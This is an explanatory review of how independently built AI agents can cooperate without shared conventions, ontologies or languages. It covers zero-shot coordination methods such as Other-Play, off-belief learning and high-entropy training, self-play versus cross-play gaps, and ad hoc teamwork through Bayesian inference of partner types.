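# Cooperation between AI agents that do not share a representation of each other

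## What it means for agents to lack a shared representation

An AI agent is a program that observes an environment and acts in it to reach a goal. Companies and research groups build agents separately, and these agents then encounter each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve that must share a road, and code editors in which language models from different providers work on the same program. Agents are heterogeneous if they differ in architecture, training, concepts or the language they use to describe things. To cooperate, they need some common ground, which is something both have and each can rely on the other having, such as a rule, a vocabulary, a goal or a body of evidence. Researchers disagree about how much common ground they need and what kind.

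Agents that are skilled at a task can still lack a shared representation. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues gave two copies of the language model Grok-3 a maze on a square grid. Each copy saw about half of the cells, and the two had to agree in conversation on every move. The first copy wrote coordinates as (row, column) without saying so, while the second wrote them as (column, row). The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the opening messages did not reveal the mismatch. Then the first copy reported that (1,2) was open path, which was correct for row 1, column 2 on its map. The second copy read this as column 1, row 2, which its own map marked as a wall.

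Most of the 32 models in that study could solve such mazes at least partly on their own, and virtually all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The Grok-3 case is striking because the two agents had identical architecture and training. They lacked only an agreed order for two numbers, which either agent could have checked with one sentence. Psychologists and linguists call such checking "grounding", the process by which speakers make sure they understand a message in the same way.

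### Four kinds of difference

The most obvious differences between agents are in how they work internally, what they can sense and what they can do. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025) mention aerial drones and ground vehicles that watch for forest fires together. They sort the possible differences into five types. Agents may observe the world differently, respond differently to what happens around them, affect the world differently, pursue different objectives, or follow different policies (rules for choosing actions based on observations). Two agents count as different in observation if their sensors would give different readings in even one state of the world. This would include two sensors that report the same fact under different names. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore compares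 agents only after translating the labels, so that renaming alone need not make them different in kind. Among language models, Hayler and colleagues separate text agents, which read a game's history and return one action at a time, from code agents, which read the rules once and write a program that plays every role.

Differences in architecture do not always harm cooperation. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, used one method to train agents for the cooperative game Yokai, but varied the type of neural network and the training settings. Pairs of agents from the same version of the code averaged 4.89, and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the error. The result covers only one game and one method, but it suggests that how an agent is built matters less than what it has learned to expect.

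An ontology is the set of concepts or variables an agent uses to represent the world. Two agents can have different ontologies and still agree on every prediction. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models assign the same probabilities to everything they both observe but differ in their latent variables, the quantities a model uses to explain its observations. For example, Alice may use temperature to explain what two widely separated parts of a gas at thermal equilibrium have in common. Bob may instead use the complete microscopic state of the first part, which includes the temperature and far more information. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions allow this choice. No measurement on the gas would distinguish the two models, but an instruction to hold "the variable" constant would require Alice to keep the temperature steady and Bob to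 fix the state of every molecule in the first part.

A description language is the formal or natural language in which an agent states its models, programs or messages. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) give the example of a computer that is trying to print an image but has no information about which format the printer accepts. The printer can print the image, and the cable works. Their other example is a laptop that is trying to send a calculation to a supercomputer but has no information about the language the supercomputer takes tasks in.

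The last kind of difference is one of convention, a choice that works only because both agents make it, where another choice would have worked as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conventions as "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the rest of the world settles them. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) cite the rule that all cars drive on the right, which lets drivers avoid each other without knowing where anyone is going. They also cite the choice between English and French, which can involve either a missing convention or a missing description language. Two agents that both speak both languages lack only a convention about which to use. If one speaks only English and the other only French, they lack a shared description language, and agreeing on a convention will not help.

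Fixing one kind of difference leaves the others in place, so it helps to identify which one is causing the problem in each case. The two Grok-3 copies shared an architecture, the concept of a cell and the English language, but failed because they did not share a convention. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a travel agent program sends a booking program a request for "a flight to New York" in a format that both accept. The message is valid, but it leaves open whether the passenger wants JFK, LaGuardia or Newark.

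### Knowing the task and knowing the partner

Two agents may understand their task in exactly the same way without having any representation of each other. A small game called Cat and Dog, which Hayler and colleagues gave to language models, shows the difference. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, tries to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice may switch on a light with no penalty, or lose 5 points to take down the wall and let Bob see the animal. She can also end the game at once, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

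Both players know all of this. When Gemini 3 Pro played Alice, it took "light on" to stand for the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to stand for the dog. In its written reasoning, each model presented its own reading as the usual or natural one. Studying the rules more closely could not have corrected either model, because the rules don't specify what the light means. If Alice thinks either reading is equally likely and expects Bob to guess, the light is worth (10 − 10)/2 = 0 points on average, while taking down the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points for certain. If she knows how Bob will read the light, using it is worth 10 points and becomes her best move.

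A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* points out, this implies nothing about what the members think the others know. For example, every student may arrive at a class knowing that the teacher will be late, while thinking that none of the others know. According to the encyclopedia, David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what behaviour to expect from one another. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) illustrate the same idea in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* with strangers who rush to help a fallen cyclist in a park. The strangers all want the same thing, but they do not know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they do not all speak one language.

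Much of the experimental work on these questions uses one formal model of a task, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world is in some state, and each agent sees only part of it. At every step, each agent picks an action based only on what it has seen and done so far. The actions together, sometimes with an element of chance, move the world to its next state, and all agents receive the same reward. The maze, in which each agent has half a map, fits this description, and so does Cat and Dog. The model has a built-in limit, though. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) makes the usual assumption that both agents know the game and know that they both know it. Their conventions can still clash under this assumption, but there is little room for their ontologies to clash, so work on clashing ontologies has had to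 use other mathematics.

### Coordination problems and mixed-motive problems

In all the examples so far, the agents want the same outcome. If they must also make matching choices to get it, they face a coordination problem. Hu, Lerer and colleagues reduce this to a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Neither knows what the other will choose, so each can only pick at random, and they have a one in ten chance of matching. Any reliable hint about the other's choice would solve the problem, and neither has a reason to give a false one.

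A mixed-motive problem is a situation in which the agents gain from cooperating but each can gain more by defecting. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose, without seeing each other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs in Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
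|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone.

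A shared language helps much less here than it does with the levers. Even if Alice and Bob understand each other perfectly, and Alice correctly predicts that Bob will cooperate, she still earns a point more by defecting. A link between their choices would change her incentive. If Bob cooperates exactly when Alice does, she earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

Members of a real team can share a goal and also have individual ones. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, give the example of footballers who all want to win but whose contracts reward some for goals and others for assists. They count this as teamwork as long as the private aims do not conflict with the common one.

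### Self-play, cross-play and the gap between them

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, while cross-play means testing it with an independently produced partner. An agent that has only played with copies of itself can settle on any convention, and self-play will not show that the choice was arbitrary.

Cat and Dog gives a small worked example. Let Agent 1 use "light on" for a cat and "light off" for a dog, and let Agent 2 do the reverse. With the payoffs above, the scores are:

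| | Agent 1 plays Bob | Agent 2 plays Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays Alice** | 10 | −10 |
| **Agent 2 plays Alice** | −10 | 10 |

Wolski and colleagues define the self-play score as the average of the diagonal, where each agent plays with itself, and the cross-play score as the average of the remaining cells. Here the self-play score is 10, which makes both agents look perfect, but the cross-play score is −10, a gap of 20.

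A small gap does not show that the agents play well. If both agents took down the wall every time, all four cells would be 5 and there would be no gap. The self-play score would be lower, but strangers would do far better together. If both agents gave up immediately, all four cells would be 1, and again there would be no gap. The gap therefore has to be interpreted together with the cross-play score. Wolski and colleagues discarded half of their 22 versions because the agents played too badly even with their own kind.

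Trained agents often score much lower with separately trained partners than with themselves, though the size of the gap depends on the task. *Overcooked* is a game in which players share a kitchen, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) contains score tables for ten agents trained separately in each of several kitchens. In the Coordination Ring layout, the agents scored between 200 and 220 with themselves. Some mixed pairs did as well, many scored low and some failed entirely. In the Cramped Room layout there was almost no gap, presumably because the space leaves few equally good ways to divide the work. Sriraman and colleagues use the whole table to group agents that succeed and fail with the same partners, and treat each group as one convention.

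### Three standards of success

"The agents cooperate" can mean that they did so on a given occasion, that they would do so with a new partner, or that at least one of them checked that the other would cooperate before it acted. Self-play results establish only the first. Cooperation with a new partner is a stronger requirement, and Stone and colleagues proposed testing it directly by replacing a random member of a working team with the new agent and measuring the team's score.

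Verification matters most where a mistake about the partner leads to a large loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 when it could have had 1. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting, and some programs use this to avoid cooperating with a defector. One program that Oesterheld discusses searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none.

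Cooperation can be verified without being robust. The simplest verifying program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies will cooperate, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of them makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) requires that agents cooperate without having identical code and that neither ever cooperate with an opponent that defects. Robust cooperation can also occur without verification. For example, two drivers from different towns who both keep right will pass each other safely without either having verified anything.

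### Six answers

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of making independently produced agents work together when they first meet. Researchers who study it assume that the designers know the same game and have agreed on a general rule for training, though, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes, not on details such as random seeds. Ad hoc teamwork, the problem of designing an agent that works well with teammates it did not choose and never trained with, assumes that the agents have a common objective and that the agent can work out what sort of teammate it has from the teammate's behaviour. Goldreich and colleagues drop the common language but assume that the agent can sense its own progress towards a goal and that its partner could help somebody. Wentworth and Lorell, who ask when one agent's concepts translate into another's, assume that both agents pick out the same observations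 and assign them the same probabilities. Fixed protocols assume a vocabulary agreed in advance. According to *G2CP* (2026), the older standards KQML and FIPA-ACL also assumed that agents already shared an ontology and wrote the content of their messages in standard languages. Program games assume that each agent can read the other's source code and understands the language it is written in.

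## Agreeing only on a design rule

Two car makers may refuse to share their driving software, and neither can train its cars alongside a rival model that does not exist yet. They can still agree on how each will produce its software. In 2020, Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule designers should agree on if their agents will have to work together on tasks that are not known in advance. A learning rule is a procedure that takes a description of a task and returns a policy for it.

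A single agreement on a design rule covers every pair of agents and every later task, whereas joint training has to be arranged again for each new partner. The agents also need no time to study each other, which matters on a road, where the first misunderstanding may cause a crash. If the rule leads everyone to compatible policies, each designer can apply it privately and know that the resulting agent will work with agents the designer has never seen. Much of the research is about whether a rule can produce compatible policies in this way.

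### Other-Play and the lever game

Hu and colleagues introduced the best-known rule, Other-Play, which relies on the symmetries of a task. A symmetry is a way of renaming the states, actions and observations that leaves the task unchanged, with the same rewards and the same chances of moving from one state to another. For example, a robot in a square room with its goal in the centre faces the same problem if someone mirrors the room from left to right and swaps the robot's "left" and "right" commands.

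Ordinary self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest score J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the policies of the two players. Other-Play searches for the pair with the highest average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after the renaming. In practice, the training program draws a random renaming for each agent at the start of every game and shows each agent the task under its own names. An understanding such as "we both go left" then fails in many of the training games, and the agents learn not to depend on it.

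The lever game shows what this changes. Suppose that nine of the ten levers pay 1.0 if both players pull the same one, and the tenth pays only 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because 1.0 is more than 0.9. But the nine are interchangeable, so separate training runs settle on different ones. Two strangers who each hold an arbitrary choice among the nine match one time in nine, and their average score is

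1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11.

No symmetry can swap the tenth lever with another, because the swap would change its payoff. Two strangers who both pull it match every time and score 0.9. Other-Play learns to pull this lever because the same scores apply during training. If a policy pulls the third lever, its partner's "third lever" could be any of the nine, so it scores 0.11 on average. A policy of pulling the tenth lever scores 0.9, about eight times as much.

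The game also provides the best argument for a shared rule over an agent that adapts to whatever partners it finds. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent designed to do as well as possible with partners produced by self-play. Those partners are spread over the nine levers, so the agent can do no better than pick one of the nine too, and it also scores 0.11. The strangers reach 0.9 only if all of them are built to follow the shared rule and pull the tenth lever. Once they are, none of them gains by switching, because any other lever earns nothing with a partner who pulls the tenth.

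Hu and colleagues also gave Other-Play a harder test, the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must use a limited supply of hints to play each colour in order from one to five, for at most 25 points. Because the colours are interchangeable, the researchers shuffled the colour names. They trained twelve agents per method, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. Agents trained with a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with each other. With Other-Play added, they averaged 23.93 with themselves and 15.32 with each other. When the agents also had to predict which cards were playable, their average with each other rose to 22.07.

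Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The sample is small, but the result is encouraging because the players had not agreed to any rule.

Some private conventions survived. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours could not disrupt this convention because it treated all colours alike.

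### Ties that the rule leaves open

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best rule that designers could share. Treutlein and colleagues found that the proof relies on the unstated assumption that each task has only one best policy under the rule. They built a small game that has two such policies.

Two players have two levers and play two rounds. They gain 1 in each round if they match and lose 1 if they do not, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. The levers are interchangeable, so in round one the players can only choose at random, and on average they score 0. If they happen to match, they now have a shared history that can guide them in round two. They can both repeat their lever or both switch to the other one, and either plan earns a certain point. If they failed to match, they choose at random again. Each plan is worth 0.5 on average over the two rounds,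 and nothing in Other-Play favours one over the other. The average scores of the possible pairs are:

| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeats after a match** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Switches after a match** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Two designers can follow the rule perfectly and still produce agents that clash. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, rather than poor training, may explain why a gap of more than 8 points remained between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi when Other-Play was used without the extra prediction task.

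They remedy this by adding a tie-breaking function to the rule. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them with this function and keeps the one that scores highest. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights that turned the record of a game into a number. All designers created it from the same random seed, so they ranked policies the same way. Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal when designers share a rule but no names for actions and observations. When each designer could choose among 32 trained policies, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical best.

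Treutlein and colleagues were not satisfied with this solution, because zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid arbitrary agreements made in advance, and a shared random seed is one. The objection seems weaker in practice, since one published number is far easier to share than an agent. They accept that tie-breaking could work where a central authority can recommend a tie-breaking function to everyone. They also accept tie-breaks that rest on a bias all designers already have, such as a preference for simple policies, which would favour repeating a lever that worked.

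Tie-breaking cannot help where every policy that is optimal under Other-Play is arbitrary. In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, one player has an extra task in the last round, so the two players are no longer interchangeable. After a failed match, the best Other-Play policies have one particular player switch levers while the other stays put, though there is no reason in the game to pick one player over the other. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random, but Other-Play never learns that policy, so no tie-breaking function can select it. They proposed that designers share only high-level ideas, and no seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and this version of the problem has no mathematical definition yet.

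### Off-belief learning and Cat and Dog

Another way to avoid ties is to choose a rule that gives only one answer. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) proposed such a rule in *Off-Belief Learning*. It controls what an agent may infer from its partner's behaviour. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green establishes that it is green, whoever gives the hint. Hu and colleagues call this kind of information grounded. If the players have agreed to hint only at playable cards, the hint also implies that the card can be played, but this inference fails with a partner who has made no such agreement.

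Off-belief learning starts from a fixed policy π₀ and computes a new policy π₁. At every step, the agent chooses the best action assuming that all past moves came from π₀ and that all future moves will come from π₁. If π₀ picks its moves at random, the agent cannot infer from a past move what the player who made it had seen, so it is left with only the grounded information.

The game Cat and Dog illustrates this. In it, Alice can signal to Bob with a light or pay to remove the wall between them.

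The calculation begins with Bob, who moves last. If he sees only the light, he must treat it as a random flick of the switch, so the animal is still equally likely to be either. A guess, which wins or loses 10 points, is then worth 0 on average, and he does better to decline for 0.5. If the wall is down, he sees the animal and guesses correctly. Alice can work all this out, and her options are:

| Alice's move | Bob's reply | Score |
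|---|---|---|
| Uses the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Ends the game | None | 1 |
| Takes down the wall | Guesses correctly | 10 − 5 = 5 |

She takes down the wall. This also beats using the light without an agreed code, which is worth 0 on average between strangers. Hu and colleagues separately trained ten agents with self-play and ten with off-belief learning. Pairs of self-play agents scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise, while pairs of off-belief agents always scored 5.

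Treating past and future differently is essential. An older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, begins with an agent that plays as well as possible with a random partner, and so treats the partner's future moves as random too. Taking down the wall then wastes 5 points, because a random Bob would ignore what he saw. In the experiment, agents at the first level of this hierarchy ended the game for 1 point, and agents at higher levels went straight to arbitrary light codes.

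Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning gives a unique policy. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The value Q of an action depends only on π₀, which is fixed, and on how π₁ plays later, which has already been calculated. π₁ then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a positive constant that controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. Each step has only one possible result, so designers who start from the same π₀ and T arrive at the same π₁ without needing a list of symmetries.

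Designers can also repeat the process, using the policy from one level as the π₀ of the next. An agent at level two assumes that its partner's past moves were sensible, and can draw careful conclusions from them. These are average Hanabi scores for two players:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
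| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The first level reaches nearly 21 points without any conventions, which gives an idea of how much they are worth in this game. Later levels bring conventions back, but in an order that every designer can reproduce. In practice the reproduction is not exact, because small training errors grow from level to level. In Cat and Dog, the higher levels began to differ between runs.

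The uniqueness proof applies only to games where players take turns. If both players act once, simultaneously, off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in an order and hiding the earlier move until both players have acted. This restores uniqueness in the lever game, so both designers would compute the same policy, but that policy is much worse than the one Other-Play finds. The second player treats the first player's hidden choice as random among the ten levers, so a 1.0 lever is worth 0.10 and the odd one out is worth 0.09. With a small T, the second player chooses at random among the nine 1.0 levers. The first player can do no better than to choose among the same nine, so the pair's expected score is 0.11.

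### High-entropy training

Other-Play needs its designers to know the symmetries of the task. In Hanabi the colours are obviously interchangeable, but a complicated task may have symmetries that nobody has noticed. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) showed that designers can sometimes manage without this knowledge by changing one setting in a standard training program.

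Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. Training programs often include a small bonus for entropy so that agents keep trying new things. Forkel and colleagues made the bonus much larger. They illustrate the effect with a game in which two players choose one of three actions at the same moment and both receive the payoff shown:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
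|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play settles on action 1 or action 2, either of which earns 2 with a partner that settled on the same action but averages 0 with strangers. Against a partner that chooses evenly among all three actions, action 1 earns (2 − 2 + 1)/3, or about 0.33, and action 3 earns 1. A large entropy bonus keeps both agents close to random during training, so both learn to prefer action 3. After training, each designer removes the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and every pair of strangers earns 1.

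Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold for the bonus above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects all the symmetries of the task. The proof covers an idealised form of training, with exact and continuous updates and a separate entry for every possible history. An earlier version of the theorem also covered updates in separate steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now offer it only as a conjecture.

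In Hanabi, two-player teams trained with a bonus weight of 0.01 scored 24.51 in self-play but only 15.45 in cross-play. Raising the weight to 0.05 increased the cross-play score to 24.45 and left self-play almost unchanged at 24.48. The previous best cross-play score was 24.30, from a much more elaborate descendant of off-belief learning. With five players, the cross-play score was 0.32 at the low setting and 21.27 at a weight of 0.08. Much of the failure that researchers had blamed on self-play in Hanabi therefore came from keeping this weight too low.

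A high bonus can fail when a good policy depends on a partner who acts reliably. Forkel and colleagues used a variant of Cat and Dog in which taking down the wall costs 3 and Bob gets 1 for declining to guess. Their agents learned to take down the wall, for a sure 7 points. When the cost was 8, taking down the wall should still have given a sure 2 points, against 1 for ending the game. But if Bob is still random enough during training to guess wrongly one time in ten after seeing the animal, his guess is worth 9 − 1 = 8 on average. That only covers the cost, so Alice learns to end the game. With a lower bonus, the agents went back to arbitrary light codes. No setting of the bonus produced the best policy.

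The same thing happened in Yokai, a cooperative memory game in which players look at face-down cards and move them to group them by colour. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could hardly learn to play.

### Separate code and separate simulators

Designers who agree on a rule will still write their own code, and small differences in the code could keep their agents from coordinating. Researchers have mostly tested zero-shot coordination by varying only the random seed of a single program, which cannot reveal this problem. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested for it using a method they call cross-implementation cross-play. They trained the Yokai agents with 22 implementations of Other-Play, which differed in the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights, the number of layers and several other details. They trained 8 seeds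 of each, or 176 agents, and kept the 11 implementations that averaged at least 5 points in self-play.

Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within an implementation (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across implementations (4.75 to 4.94). The closeness of the two averages supports the usual way of testing.

Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other games, other training algorithms or other rules such as off-belief learning. One team wrote all 22 versions and varied nothing about the symmetries. Separate companies might disagree about the symmetries, since each would have to decide for itself which names in the task are interchangeable.

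The designers might also disagree about the task. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard problem assumes every designer trains on an identical copy of the simulator. This assumption is easy to meet for a card game with printed rules. It is much less likely to hold in the paper's example, where rescue robots from different manufacturers meet after an earthquake and have different sensors and different models of the site.

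Anwar and colleagues propose treating the true task as a hidden fact and each designer's version as a private, slightly wrong observation of it. The agents train on many combinations of tasks and observations. They show that this turns the problem back into ordinary zero-shot coordination, so existing rules apply. The designers no longer need the same simulator, but they all still need to know the range of possible tasks and how each version may be wrong.

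### Agents that avoid useful conventions

A rule that prevents arbitrary conventions can also prevent helpful ones. Suppose Alice and Bob play ten rounds of Cat and Dog and see the result after each. If they take down the wall every time, they earn 50 points. If Alice instead uses the same code for the light every round and Bob guesses its meaning in the first, they average 0 points in that round, but the result reveals the code and they can earn 90 points in the other nine. An off-belief agent at the first level would never establish a code this way, because it treats every earlier use of the light as random and so learns nothing from it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often establish conventions during a game and that their method does not capture this.

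Agents that share only a design rule can fail to coordinate, as results from the kitchen game Overcooked show. Players prepare and deliver dishes, and in the newer version, OvercookedV2, some players lack information that others have. Two of its kitchens require partners to form a convention as they play. For these kitchens, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists published Other-Play scores of 121 and 175 in self-play, where agents play with the partners they trained with, and −3 and −11 in cross-play, where they play with agents trained separately. Designers can try to prepare an agent by training it with deliberately varied partners, as in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Chirra and colleagues obtained much higher cross-play scores from policies that language models wrote as code.

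Agents can also settle on a choice during the game if each can see what the other is considering. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, took this idea from the way people follow each other's gaze. They tested it in a game where two players deliberate for seven steps and must then privately pick the same one of five cards. The cards are interchangeable, so agents can't coordinate by picking the odd one out, as Other-Play agents do in the lever game. Other-Play agents did no better than chance (one in five), even when paired with themselves. High-entropy training also stayed at chance in cross-play, whatever the size of the bonus.

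The new method, MATE, adds two things to Other-Play. At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous attention map, which shows how much weight the partner's network gave to each part of the scene. Training also rewards each agent for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next. In the card game, the agents gradually focused on the same card and then picked it. They matched 87 per cent of the time in self-play and 82 per cent with strangers. When Benintendi and colleagues removed either the partner's map or the reward, the agents matched only at chance. When they removed Other-Play, the agents matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance with strangers, so shared attention did not remove the need for the design rule.

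The advantage was smaller in a kitchen from OvercookedV2, where each agent could see only part of the room. MATE scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 125 for high-entropy training and 117 for Other-Play. The standard errors of the last two scores are 14 and 11, so the order of the three methods is uncertain.

MATE requires more common ground than the other methods. Training it requires a detector that picks out the relevant objects, and each agent needs access to its partner's attention map throughout the game. Two car makers who adopted it would have to agree on a format for these maps and let each other's cars read them on the road.

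## Inferring the partner from its behaviour

A design rule such as Other-Play helps only if the partner's designers follow it too. This rules out many partners, including machines already in use, agents whose makers never heard of the rule, and people. Ad hoc teamwork makes one agent responsible for adapting to the other. If that agent can learn how its partner behaves by watching, its designer needs no agreement with anyone.

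When Stone and colleagues posed the challenge of cooperating without prior coordination in 2010, they limited it to tasks to which every team member can contribute. Mirsky and colleagues add that the agent cannot assign roles beforehand or rewrite its teammates' policies, although its actions may influence theirs. Robot soccer researchers use the substitution test, in which the agent replaces one member of a team, and look for a player that performs well on any team it joins.

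The result depends on which teammates an agent is tested with. A player may fit in well with ten teammates who pass often but badly with an eleventh who dribbles. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for this research, notes that the field has no standard set of test teammates. Researchers design their own, so nobody can compare scores across papers.

### Guessing the partner's type

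The classic method gives the agent a list of types. Each type is a complete policy, which specifies how likely a teammate of that type is to take each action in each situation. The agent starts with a probability for every type and revises it with Bayes' rule as it watches:

P(type | actions) = P(actions | type) × P(type) / P(actions)

Suppose two delivery robots, Alice and Bob, meet repeatedly in a corridor. They pass if both keep to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they block each other. Alice considers Bob equally likely to be either of two types. Type A keeps left with probability 0.8, and type B with probability 0.3. Bob keeps left at their first two meetings.

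| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability before** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Chance of two lefts** | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| **Product** | 0.32 | 0.045 |
| **Probability after** | 0.32 / 0.365 ≈ 0.88 | 0.045 / 0.365 ≈ 0.12 |

Alice can now predict Bob's third move. The chance that he keeps left is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.74, so she should keep left too.

In longer tasks, the agent also has to plan. Many methods use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and samples the teammates' moves using the agent's current beliefs about their types. Other methods prepare a policy for each type in advance and switch between these policies. According to Mirsky and colleagues, the MeLIBA method trains an agent to choose some actions to learn about its teammate.

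### A partner that fits no type

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the types on the list. Suppose Bob actually alternates between keeping left and keeping right. After 20 meetings he has gone left ten times and right ten times. This record is (0.21/0.16)¹⁰, or about 15, times as likely under type B as under type A, so Alice is 94 per cent sure that Bob is type B. She therefore keeps right every time and blocks him at every second meeting. More data makes her surer that he is type B but doesn't help her pass him, even though his next move is perfectly predictable.

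A high posterior probability for one type means that it fits the partner's behaviour better than the other types do, but it may still fit badly. PLASTIC, a method that Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, partly addresses this problem. One version starts from models of earlier teammates and adjusts them to the new teammate's behaviour, which works best if the new teammate resembles an earlier one.

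Partners who change type cause a related problem. Suppose Bob behaves like a typical type A for 100 meetings, choosing left in 80 of them, and then switches to type B. Alice's odds now favour type A so strongly that she needs about 92 typical type-B meetings before she considers the two types equally likely again. Mirsky and colleagues describe several fixes, including letting the agent's beliefs drift back towards their starting values and running a separate detector for sudden changes in behaviour. Both make the agent less certain about partners who never change.

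### Learning from earlier teammates

Early researchers wrote the list of partner types by hand. Barrett and colleagues drew theirs from programs that a large class of students had written for an assignment, which gave them more variety than one research group would probably invent.

*ReCollab* (2025) treats PLASTIC as the standard example of teammate modelling. One version, PLASTIC-Policy, stores records of what happened with each earlier team, along with a policy that worked well with that team. When the agent joins a new team, it searches each earlier team's records for the situation most similar to the one before the latest change, then compares what happened next in the record with what just happened. It assigns more probability to teams whose records match more closely and plays the policy it learned with the most likely team. This method does not require an explicit model of each teammate's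 decisions.

Experience with real teammates is hard to get, so researchers now often train agents with simulated ones. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) calls training with a diverse population a dominant method. In Fictitious Co-Play, the best-known version, the designer trains several pairs of agents from different random seeds and saves copies from the start, middle and end of training, so that the copies range from clumsy to skilled. The designer then trains one new agent to maximize its average score with all of these copies. Later methods produce more variety by rewarding the population for behaving unpredictably as a whole, or by giving each agent random private bonuses for actions such as picking up plates.

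A single agent trained this way may learn a compromise that works only passably with every partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this risk with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or declines and scores 0. He then learns the number. Different Alices use different codes.

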